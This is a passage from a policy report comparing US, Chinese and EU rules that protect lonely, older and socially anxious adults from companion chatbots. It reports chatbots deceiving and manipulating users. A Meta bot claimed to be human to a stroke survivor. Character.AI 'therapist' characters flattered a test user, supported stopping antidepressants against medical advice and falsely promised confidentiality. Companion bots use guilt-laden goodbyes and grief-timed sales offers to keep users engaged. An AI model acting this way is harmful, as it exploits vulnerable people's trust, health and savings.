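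Apps that sell conversation practice can reward people for using the app rather than for talking to others. Social Anchor advertises practice conversations for socially anxious people, reserves voice practice and custom scenarios for its paid version, and rewards daily streaks. A user could keep a streak going for a year without speaking to the person they were practicing to talk to. A streak that counted conversations with people would suit that user better, though the app would have to rely on the user's own reports.

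A landing page for Affiny, a voice companion, makes the most direct case for replacing friends with AI. It promises "no social debt" and says that turning to a friend means managing how they see your vulnerability and wondering whether you're a burden. The page also promotes the AI for rehearsal, recommending that users practise conversations with it as often as they like. But the worry about being a burden is the kind of belief a socially anxious person needs to test with a friend, because only a friend can prove it wrong.

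It is unclear how common such advertising is. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) identified 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Searching those listings for words such as "shy", "anxious" and "judgment" would show how many companies advertise this way. Investigators would need the companies' advertising settings and the labels they attach to customers to find out whether any of them also single out anxious users after they sign up.

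## What protection do adults have in the United States?

Few U.S. laws specifically protect adults who use companion chatbots. Depending on the state, the company may have to tell users that the chatbot is software and refer them to a crisis line if they mention suicide. Oregon and Washington have also banned chatbots from flirting, pleading or pretending to be lonely, but only with users under 18. A Senate bill whose title refers to seniors would protect adults of all ages from some of these tactics.

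### Four state laws compared

New York's companion chatbot law took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's on January 1, 2026, according to LexBlog. Oregon and Washington passed theirs in 2026, and both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

All four states require companies to have a plan for users of any age who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. New York's rule, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, is typical in requiring the company to make reasonable efforts to detect such messages and refer the user to a crisis service. These plans could save lives, but they don't protect someone who is slowly losing money or friends.

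The states differ more on disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a section of the state's business law, requires companies to tell all users that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must give this notice when a conversation starts, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) sets similar intervals for adults. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) require a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human.

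| State | When adults must learn it is AI | Ban on telling adults it is human | Extra rules for minors | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start and every three hours | No specific ban | None in this law | Attorney general |
| California | If a reasonable person would be misled | No specific ban | Break reminders; limits on sexual content | Injured users |
| Oregon | If a reasonable person would be misled | No specific ban | Bans on simulated romance, dependence and distress | Injured users |
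| Washington | At the start and every three hours | Yes | Hourly reminders; bans on manipulative techniques | Injured users and the attorney general |

The "reasonable person" test gives the least protection to people with cognitive impairment, who may be convinced by a character that most adults would recognise as software. Thongbue Wongbandue, who had suffered a stroke, repeatedly asked Meta's chatbot whether it was real, and it told him that it was. Washington's law would require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent that answer, whatever the user's age. Oregon's specific ban on chatbots misrepresenting their identity when asked applies only if the company has reason to believe that the user is a minor.

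By August 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed chatbot laws in 15 states. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) found that Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island also require reminders every three hours for all users, while Idaho and Nebraska, like California and Oregon, require them only for minors. It also reports that some states apply restrictions to all users so that companies don't have to check ages.

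### The bans that stop at 18

Suppose Ruth, the invented 74-year-old widow, and her 17-year-old neighbour each tell a chatbot that they want to delete their account, and each gets the reply, "I'll be so lonely without you." Once the Oregon and Washington laws take effect, their bans on such messages would require a company that knew the neighbour's age to take reasonable measures to prevent that reply to him, but they would not protect Ruth.

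Oregon's rules for minors also cover simulated romantic interest, simulated emotional dependence on the user, and rewards or affirmations meant to maximise time spent with the chatbot. Washington lists eight kinds of manipulative technique, including excessive praise designed to prolong use, prompts to return for emotional support, and statements that promote isolation from family or friends. A chatbot also may not ask a minor for gifts or purchases by claiming they are needed to keep the relationship going. This rule might be more useful to adults, who are more likely to have money to spend.

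Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that California's law contains no comparable list, even for minors. Like minors, adults on companion platforms do receive a warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The bans also focus on guilt and sadness, but the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments was a hint at something left unsaid, which plays on curiosity. Oregon's rule on goodbyes covers simulated distress, loneliness, abandonment, and attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy, so it probably wouldn't cover a cheerful hint. Washington's list only gives examples, so a court could decide that the state's ban covers the hint too.

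There is a reasonable case for treating adults differently from children. Many adults want a romantic chatbot, and a ban on simulated romance would take away the product they chose. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from a privacy professionals' association, describes chatbot bills as seeking "to regulate loneliness". Adults also have a stronger constitutional claim than children to choose what they read and hear. But these arguments are weaker for some items on the lists. Few adults would choose a chatbot that pleads with them when they try to cancel, and a state could ban that while still allowing simulated romance.

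Lawmakers are still concentrating on children. California's next companion chatbot bill is titled "Companion chatbots: children's safety", according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), and the state Assembly passed it on August 31. The New York Legislature has passed a bill against companion features that it considers unsafe for minors.

### Which chatbots do these laws cover?

Most older adults who confide in a chatbot use a general assistant, so a law with a narrow definition of "companion" could exclude them. Oregon's law applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by doing three things: remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. An assistant that responds for hours to a widower's troubles but never asks about them unprompted may fall outside this definition.

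California's broader definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which arguably includes ChatGPT. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but many people use the same assistant to find recipes and to talk about grief.

Oregon's law also has two exemptions that matter to older adults. One covers software that operates solely to assist or support the care of patients or residents in a facility, so a company could argue that a companion supplied to care homes is exempt. The other covers stand-alone voice assistants and smart speakers. California and Washington exempt these devices only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to elicit emotional responses, but Oregon sets no such condition. The maker of a talking tabletop companion might therefore claim the exemption, although a court could decide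 that the product does much more than a smart speaker.

### Who can enforce the rules?

Injured users in California and Oregon can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, and can seek attorney's fees. This could make small cases worth bringing. A lawyer might turn down an older woman's claim for $360 in unwanted subscription payments but accept one for $1,000 plus fees. She would still have to show that the company broke one of these laws, and neither forbids using guilt to keep an adult subscribed.

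Washington treats violations of its companion chatbot law as breaches of its general consumer protection act. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that individuals can sue, but the law sets no fixed minimum payment, according to LexBlog. A user would therefore have to prove her losses.

New Yorkers can't sue under their state's AI companion law, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day under the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* section. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that the money goes to a suicide prevention fund, so an injured user gets none of it. A state official can, however, pursue a practice that costs thousands of people so little each that any one of them might never notice it.

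### When does a well-being chatbot become a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a product is a medical device mainly by what the company says it is for. Software intended to treat or diagnose a disease is generally a device. Since 2016, federal law has excluded software from that category if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating or preventing a disease. Under FDA guidance, wellness products can claim to help people relax or manage stress, but a claim to treat an anxiety disorder, for example, is a medical claim. A company could therefore sell a chatbot that "helps you feel at ease around people" as a wellness product, but would need the FDA's permission to sell the same chatbot as a treatment for social anxiety disorder.

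The FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device rules against certain low-risk apps, including some that help people with diagnosed anxiety practise coping skills. The agency had not authorised any mental health devices based on generative AI when one of its advisory committees discussed them in November 2025.

This arrangement can favour vague promises, because a company that claims to treat social anxiety disorder may have to prove it, while one that offers a caring friend does not. Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot, told the health news site STAT in 2025 that her company had closed its therapy chatbot largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA requirements. Daniel, the invented 29-year-old who thinks his colleagues find him ridiculous, might have been better off with a tested treatment than with a companion whose maker promises nothing measurable. But requiring approval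 for every supportive chatbot could take cheap help away from people who have no therapist.

Some states have restricted AI therapy. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. The same year, Nevada barred AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care. Seven of the 2026 state laws, including those of Colorado and Georgia, restrict chatbots from giving advice at the level of a licensed health professional, according to Gluck and Fryc's tracker. A companion chatbot presented as a friend can usually avoid such rules, even if its users treat it as a therapist.

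### Utah's limits on advertising and data

Utah's HB 452, a 2025 law, regulates how mental health chatbots make money. It covers generative AI chatbots that hold conversations like those a person would have with a therapist, if the company presents them as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe they could.

The law forbids companies from selling or sharing users' messages or identifiable health information, with exceptions such as sending information to a health care provider with the user's consent. If the chatbot recommends a product during a conversation, the company must clearly label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. Companies also may not use what a user says to choose which products to advertise or to adjust how an advertisement looks. For example, if a user tells a mental health chatbot that she can't sleep, the company may not use that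 remark to show her an advertisement for herbal tea.

The law makes an exception that lets companies use a person's messages to decide whether to show an advertisement for the chatbot itself. A company could apparently wait until a user sounded frightened and then offer her the paid version. The complaint about Replika alleged something similar, and for a subscription business such an offer may be worth more than an advertisement for tea. The law also does not cover a companion that nobody would mistake for mental health support. Even so, it protects both adults and children, and it directly addresses how companies profit from users, which most companion laws do not.

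### What happened when campaigners tested "therapist" characters

The characters people use for therapy often come from companies that don't claim to provide it. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, describes testers' conversations with five of the most-used generic "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. The company's terms prohibit characters that give medical advice, but the testers found them easily.

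At first the characters discouraged the test user from suddenly stopping antidepressants. As the conversations went on, two of them began to support the user in tapering off the medication under their supervision and wrote personalised tapering plans. One encouraged the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's. Another reply began, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The characters flattered the user and often agreed with harmful ideas. All five falsely said that the conversations were confidential.

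In these five conversations with a test user, the characters' first answers were much safer than their later ones, so a safety check of one question, or a few, could miss the problem. The conversations can't show how often real patients receive such advice. The testers also noted that the company sent follow-up emails urging users to continue their conversations, and that the chats had no timestamps, which could make it harder to notice how long they had lasted.

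Hengesbach and Winters call for safety testing and a ban on chatbots that falsely claim a licence, expertise or privacy. They also want regulators to enforce existing laws. The Consumer Federation of America has since published a model law, *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, for legislators to adapt.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

Consumer law already covers adults. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in almost every business, and states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as older people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. There looks to be a strong case for deception when a chatbot "therapist" falsely promises confidentiality. The case against claiming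 that a chatbot "genuinely cares" is weaker, because a company could argue that no reasonable person takes the claim literally. That argument is less convincing if the company advertises to people who are anxious or confused.

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone, but only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the injury outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. A chatbot that pleads with people not to cancel might meet these conditions if many of them keep paying. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, but emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough. The FTC would therefore find it easier to act over unwanted payments than over emotional harm.

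The FTC also usually can't fine a company for its first breach of the general ban. It can order the company to stop, then fine it for disobeying the order. This makes the law a weak deterrent to a company that expects to be caught only once.

State officials have used state consumer laws to press for changes. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) reports that 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies in December 2025 about sycophantic and delusional replies. The incidents they listed included the deaths of adults, among them an 83-year-old woman killed by her son.

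### What is the FTC investigating?

The FTC's September 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots focuses on children and teenagers. The agency asked seven companies for information by age group but put everyone aged 25 or older in one group, so a company could answer in full without revealing whether its 80-year-old users fared worse than its 30-year-old users.

In February 2026, Senators Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, who lead the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), asked the FTC to consider extending the inquiry to older adults and people with disabilities. They pointed out that the FTC had named the elderly as a vulnerable population in its resolution authorising the inquiry. They also said that they respected older people's autonomy and that AI could help older people live independently. Their letter asked for better information and a staff briefing by February 27, but not for any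 restriction on companion chatbots.

The FTC can also compel companies to hand over documents, and their executives to testify, when it suspects a breach of consumer protection law. It could use that power to investigate harm to older or anxious adults. These demands only gather evidence, though, and the FTC would have to bring a case or reach a settlement to change what a company may do.

### The Senior Chatbot Protection Act

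The U.S. Senate's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026) would do more for adults than any of the four state companion laws. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. Despite its name, most of its duties apply to users of every age, and companies would not have to check anyone's age. It defines older adults as people aged 65 and over and uses the term mainly in provisions on accessible notices, official guidance and the kinds of decision that need extra warnings.

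The bill covers chatbots that accept open-ended questions and adapt their answers, including general assistants and connected devices. It exempts only chatbots that give limited replies and can't talk about anything outside a narrow purpose. A chatbot would have to say that it is AI at the start of each conversation and at regular intervals, and could not claim to be human or a licensed professional.

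Companies would also have to take reasonable steps to prevent deceptive or manipulative designs that do any of six things:

- encourage excessive reliance or prolonged engagement
- take advantage of age-related limitations, including memory impairment and those related to social isolation
- discourage people from seeking help from family, carers or professionals
- encourage them to put the chatbot before real relationships or activities
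- persistently urge them to continue after they have tried to leave
- use emotionally coercive language to make them feel guilty, distressed or afraid about leaving.

Under the bill, these rules do not prohibit a chatbot designed to reduce loneliness or provide "benign companionship". Sam could still keep Ruth company, but he could not plead with her to stay. It is less clear whether the bill would bar him from hinting once that he had something else to tell her, because a single hint is neither persistent nor coercive. The FTC would have to argue that the hint was a manipulative way of prolonging engagement. The bill does not define "manipulative" or "excessive", so much would depend on how the FTC and the courts interpret those words.

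The bill's privacy rules are stricter than its sponsor's summary suggests. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act* describes limits on using sensitive conversations "without clear consent". Under the bill's text, companies may keep or disclose ordinary conversations for extra purposes if the user consents. But if the user is in crisis or is making an important decision about health, money or guardianship, the company may keep or disclose the conversation only for a few necessary purposes, such as providing the service or preventing fraud, even with consent. A bankrupt company might still be able to transfer such chats to a buyer, as Character.AI plans to do if it goes bankrupt, if the transfer was necessary to keep the service running.

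Breaking the law would count as breaking an FTC rule, which would let the agency seek penalties for a first offence. Each knowing or reckless violation of the consumer protections could cost up to $50,000. State attorneys general could also sue, but the bill gives individual users no new right to do so. The FTC would have to give a company 60 days to fix a first violation before acting, unless the violation involved intentional deception, a substantial risk of imminent harm, or repeated or continuing misconduct. If none of these exceptions applied, a company could use a guilt-inducing goodbye until the FTC noticed, then remove it and pay nothing.

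### Support and objections

*Alliance Praises New Legislation Establishing Guardrails to Protect Older Americans* (Alliance for Retired Americans, 2026) and *FPF Statement on the Senior Chatbot Protection Bill* (Wrigley) welcomed the proposal. Bills about children have met more resistance. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticises a federal children's bill for imposing one approach to parenting on every household. That objection hardly applies to the senior bill, which gives relatives no control over an older person's account.

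The bill has other weaknesses. If Ruth asked whether she should postpone her eye operation, the chatbot would have to tell her that it was not a licensed professional, that she should check its answer with someone suitable, and that no professional privilege protected the conversation. One such warning may be useful, but a person with several illnesses could receive them constantly. Some of the older adults whom Shi and colleagues interviewed felt that safety interruptions took away their control of the conversation. Companies would also have to detect decisions like Ruth's by analysing conversations that the bill is supposed to keep private.

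The sponsors sometimes present the bill as a response to fraud. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act* cites $7.7 billion in losses that Americans over 60 reported from internet crime in 2025. Most of the bill's duties fall on the companies that run chatbots. Those duties would do little to stop a criminal who uses AI to write emails, and are much better suited to addressing exploitation by the companies.

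The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Federal bills about children have gone further. Gluck and Fryc's August tracker listed two that had passed a Senate committee and one that had passed the House.

### Proposals to find out more

The U.S. Senate's *Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would fund research but place no duties on companies. It would ask the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI affects people aged 65 and over. The study would cover chatbots, voice assistants and robots, and examine benefits such as companionship and risks such as fraud, excessive use and overreliance. The government could spend at most $2 million on the study over two years.

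The bill would be a cheap way to fill some of the gaps in the evidence, but its timetable is tight. Officials would have up to 60 days to seek a contract for the study and would have to give Congress the results within a year of the bill becoming law. That would leave about ten months at most for the research, too little to repeat a year-long survey of loneliness, let alone follow people as they develop dementia. AARP and the American Psychological Association support the bill, according to *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Study How AI Tools Impact Older Americans*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office. The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its health committee after it was introduced on June 24.

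On July 29, Gillibrand and Kelly also sent questions to nine companies, which Kelly's office listed as including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the makers of Replika and Character.AI. They wrote on the letterhead of the Senate Special Committee on Aging and requested answers by August 31. The senators asked how many users the companies had in each of seven age groups, three of them above 65, and whether the companies recorded hospitalisations, financial losses or deaths. They also asked how the companies allowed for cognitive impairment, what limited or ended a user's engagement, and whether independent researchers could see the data.

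Full answers would be more useful than most of the available surveys, because the companies know how long people stay and what they pay. But the letters were requests that the companies could decline. The senators also did not ask how much older users spent or what happened when they tried to cancel, and those answers would be the most direct evidence of exploitation.

### Social anxiety is missing

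None of the four state laws, the two Senate bills or the senators' letters mentions social anxiety. The closest references are to social isolation, mental health and disability. Social anxiety disorder can qualify as a disability under US law if it is severe enough, so the senators' requests about people with disabilities might cover some people with the disorder, but they would not cover shy people without a diagnosis.

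A law that named social anxiety might not help Daniel much anyway. To apply special rules to him, a company would first have to learn that he was socially anxious, and it could also use that knowledge to sell him more. Rules that apply to everyone avoid this problem. If it passed, the Senior Chatbot Protection Act would forbid a chatbot to manipulate Daniel into putting it before real relationships, even though he is not a senior.

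### Have federal efforts to override state laws changed anything?

Many technology companies prefer one national rule to differing state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he directed his advisers to draft a national law that would override many of those state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

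States have continued to pass chatbot laws since then. MultiState reported in June 2026 that comprehensive federal legislation remained stalled, while state laws on companion chatbots were becoming more similar. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. There is no sign in that total that legislators have lost interest, though some may have weakened their bills to avoid a lawsuit.

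The Senior Chatbot Protection Act would set a minimum standard and let states enforce any law that protects users at least as well, so companies would not get the single standard they want. The executive order poses more risk to adults than to children because it told the president's advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. If Congress followed that plan, Washington State could keep its ban on chatbots that beg minors to stay, but might lose its rule against chatbots telling confused older adults that they are human.

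## How do China and the European Union protect vulnerable users?

China has rules specifically for emotionally responsive chatbots, and most of them protect adults as well as children. The European Union (EU) has no rules specific to these chatbots and relies instead on a ban on AI that exploits certain vulnerabilities, and on older consumer and privacy laws.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares China's draft rules with the laws of New York and California. She finds that the American laws let adults decide how close to get to a chatbot, and that they intervene only to prevent extremes such as suicide. China's draft treats users as vulnerable and is meant to protect their relationships with other people.

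### China's rules for human-like chatbots

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction took effect on July 15, 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with four other agencies. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking and offer the public in China ongoing emotional interaction, according to a law firm's full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Customer service bots, study aids and work assistants are exempt if they don't offer such interaction.

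A general assistant can therefore fall under the Measures if people use it as a companion. In an interview in 冯's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said the test is whether the emotional interaction is ongoing, so a work tool that quietly began remembering users' feelings would be covered. The Measures probably don't reach companies based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

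Two of the bans in Article 8 come close to a ban on exploitation. Companies may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They also may not cater excessively to users and induce dependence or addiction, damaging the users' real relationships. In the Chinese wording quoted in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), the damage to relationships seems to be part of the offence, so a company could argue that inducing dependence doesn't break the rule by itself. That reading could leave isolated users less protected, such as a widow whose friends have all died, because they have few relationships to damage.

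Article 10 partly fills that gap by forbidding companies to make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. But a company that was only trying to keep users from leaving might say it had no such goal.

The rule on leaving is more concrete. When a user asks to leave, through a button, a spoken command or a keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to delay her. Unlike Oregon's ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes, China's rule covers users of any age and any tactic that prolongs the chat. It is less clear whether typing "Good night, Sam" counts as asking to leave. If it doesn't, Sam could still reply by hinting at something left unsaid.

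Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI, and repeat this prominently to anyone who shows signs of overdependence. After every two hours of continuous use, they must also remind users to watch the time. Daniel, the invented 29-year-old who talked to his chatbot for 50 minutes after missing a party, could do that every night without getting the two-hour reminder.

If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must try to calm her and encourage her to seek help. If she is clearly about to harm herself, or is suffering a major financial loss, the company must step in and tell her guardian or emergency contact. Companies need explicit consent or a legal basis to share users' conversations with anyone else, and must let users copy and delete their conversations. Companies also need separate consent to train models on conversations that contain sensitive personal information.

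A company must also send a safety assessment to its provincial regulator when it launches a service, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, how old they are and how the company protects older users. US senators could only ask companies for much of the same information. The Measures don't require anyone to publish the assessments, so independent researchers may never see them.

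### Older users and the missing ban

Article 15 is the only article devoted to older adults. It requires companies to give them more guidance on healthy use, display safety warnings prominently, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and protect their legal rights. These duties are modest. Thongbue Wongbandue's conversation with Meta's chatbot had a warning at the top, but it did little to protect him.

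Article 13 of the draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) would have forbidden services from simulating an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to that user. The final text dropped this ban and forbids virtual relatives and virtual partners only for minors.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
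| Simulated relatives | Banned for older users | Banned for minors |
| Emergency contact | Minors and older users must give a guardian or contact when they register | All users must give necessary details, such as age and a guardian or contact |
| Danger to a user's money | Company tells an older user's contact | Company steps in and tells any user's contact if the loss is major |
| Explicit suicide threat | A human takes over the conversation | Company steps in with help; no mention of a human taking over |
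| After two hours | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent for chats containing sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

So older adults lost one protection specific to them, while others were extended to all users. The regulator has not given a clear reason for dropping the ban on virtual sons and granddaughters. *告别“赛博恋人”？* (程, 2026) reports that an official explaining the Measures described companionship for older people as a promising use, and Article 6 encourages companies to expand it. The regulator may have dropped the ban because it would have ruled out some obvious products, but that is a guess.

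If Ruth, the invented 74-year-old widow, had lived in Shanghai, the ban would have stopped companies from offering her a chatbot that imitated her late husband, Tom, even if she had asked for one. She could still have kept Sam, who plays a kindly man and not a relative. The ban looks paternalistic because it would have allowed a 45-year-old widow to have a chatbot of her husband, yet people can still understand that a spouse has died after they turn 60.

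There was a good case for part of the ban, though. A chatbot that plays a grandson can easily ask for money, and a person with dementia may believe he is real. A company that could switch off Tom would have far more power over Ruth than one that could switch off Sam. A narrower ban could have protected people who can't keep in mind that the relative is software, and prohibited any sales pitch in a relative's voice. The final Measures leave both problems to the general ban on emotional manipulation.

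### Monitoring, vague terms and low fines

The Measures affected products before they took effect. Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were winding down the tools for creating companions on their assistants. ByteDance's Doubao, the most widely used chatbot in China, announced on July 3 that it would remove its custom characters on July 15 and end access to the related data after October 15. Rules meant to protect people attached to a chatbot thus ended some of those attachments with less than two weeks' notice, and according to 冯, some users wrote that they were heartbroken. Zhang thought the companies had closed the feature because they couldn't check every character for emotional use.

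Other products changed less. 冯 found that one companion app had added identity checks by mid-July but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

The identity checks also have drawbacks. In August, the overseas edition of People's Daily found that companion apps including EVE and MoMood required adults to enter their name, identity card number and an emergency contact's phone number. Under these rules, the company may have to phone a relative whom an older user was trying not to worry. For people with social anxiety, the possibility of such a call could make a chatbot another place where others might judge them. The duty to warn a contact could still save lives or prevent financial losses, but how much it helps depends on how accurately software can detect danger.

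Companies also don't know exactly what they must detect. Zhang said that nobody has set measurable thresholds for when a chatbot is inducing addiction or when a user's emotions require a human to step in. *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (2026), an essay in the legal newspaper 法治日报 (Legal Daily), argues that regulators can't find manipulation by checking replies one at a time, because the effect depends on how strong, frequent and well timed the replies are. Technical standards would have to turn phrases like "excessive catering" into something testable. Until they do, some companies may, out of caution, remove warmth that helps people, while careless companies can claim that they never broke the rules.

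The same Measures control political speech by banning content that goes against "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that it considers damaging. These bans could affect companionship because older people like to talk about the past. An 83-year-old Chinese user has lived through a famine and the start of the Cultural Revolution, and a companion chatbot trained to avoid forbidden history might change the subject if he brought up what happened to his family.

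The fines under the Measures are small. A company that manipulated customers out of their money without endangering anyone's life or health would face at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), and only if the case was serious or the company refused to correct the problem. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. In the earlier churn example, the extra $25 from each of 600 customers would cover the 100,000-yuan fine. The regulator's power to shut down a service is a much stronger deterrent. China's other laws also apply, and its privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

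The Measures have no provisions specific to social anxiety. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise them for sorting users only by age and propose adding people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems. Under their suggested wording, a company would need the agreement of such a user's chosen contact before offering emotional companionship. This requirement is a barrier, although they describe it as a warning system instead. An adult who dreads being judged might well give up on the chatbot rather than ask someone for permission to use it.

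### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban covers only systems that have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

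In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the ban. They don't bind the courts, but they give the best indication of which cases a regulator might pursue.

Piet, a hypothetical 79-year-old widower in Utrecht, uses a companion chatbot that sells extra hours of voice calls. The software has learned that he buys most when he has been talking about his wife late at night, so it makes its offers then. In ten months he spends €9,000 of his €20,000 savings.

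Piet's lawyer would first have to connect his vulnerability to his age. The guidelines confirm that "age" includes old age, and give the example of AI that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to target them with deceptive offers. If Piet's memory is failing, he fits this example well. If his mind is sharp, the company could reply that it exploited his grief, which a man of 40 can also feel. He also can't easily rely on his social situation. The guidelines say that loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, since anyone may experience it. He would have to argue that his loneliness comes from his age, perhaps because most of his friends have died and he can no longer drive.

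The remaining elements are easier to establish. Offers timed to his grief are good evidence that the system exploited his weakness rather than merely serving a lonely customer. The company need not have intended to distort his behaviour, since the effect is enough. Its sales records would help show that effect if Piet bought far less when the same offer arrived at noon. Under the guidelines, harm can be financial or psychological as well as physical, and its severity, duration and reversibility all matter. Losing nearly half his savings at 79 would probably be serious enough to qualify, but an unwanted subscription at €15 a month probably wouldn't.

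### Is social anxiety a disability?

Suppose Daniel lived in Dublin and used the chatbot that charges by the minute and messages him on evenings when he has avoided people. He is lonely, but he is 29 and earns a normal salary, so he could not rely on his age or his social or economic situation under Article 5(1)(b). His case would depend on whether his anxiety counts as a disability.

The AI Act uses the definition of disability in an EU accessibility law, which covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments that, together with various barriers, may hinder someone from participating in society on an equal basis with others. A person who has turned down promotions for ten years because he can't speak in meetings has a good argument that his social anxiety disorder meets this definition. Someone who dreads parties but otherwise manages probably doesn't. The definition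 doesn't mention a diagnosis, but without one a person would find it hard to prove that his impairment was long-term.

As a result, the same message, sent at the same moment for the same reason, could be illegal when it reaches a severely anxious man and legal when it reaches a moderately anxious one. 董 and 汪 present the EU's law as a broader model than China's because it covers vulnerabilities other than age. It is broader, but the guidelines' treatment of loneliness makes it narrower than they suggest.

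Daniel would also have to show significant harm, and a few euros an evening wouldn't be enough. If he stopped seeing anyone and lost his job after a year of such evenings, the harm would be serious, but he would have to link it to the chatbot. The existing surveys wouldn't help him do that, and the company would point out that he was avoiding people before he downloaded the app.

If Daniel's anxiety isn't a disability, he could turn to Article 5(1)(a), which protects everyone. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm. According to the guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer planning them, and the emotional cues in companion apps could make users dependent and lead to serious harm. Daniel would still have to persuade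 a regulator that "How was today? I'm around if you want to talk" is manipulative, even though a good friend might send the same message.

The Act's separate disclosure rule requires companies to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, a test similar to the one in California and Oregon. But under the Act's preamble, companies should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant to interact with them. This would help a confused user of a companion chatbot sold for older people more than one who, like Wongbandue, met a chatbot on a general messaging app.

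### Consumer law asks for less harm

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on sales tactics since 2005, may be more useful to both men. Under the directive, a practice can be unfair without causing significant harm if it is likely to make consumers take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission's 2021 guidance includes among these decisions the choice to keep using a service, such as scrolling further through a feed, so a hint that keeps someone in a chat could count as an unfair practice.

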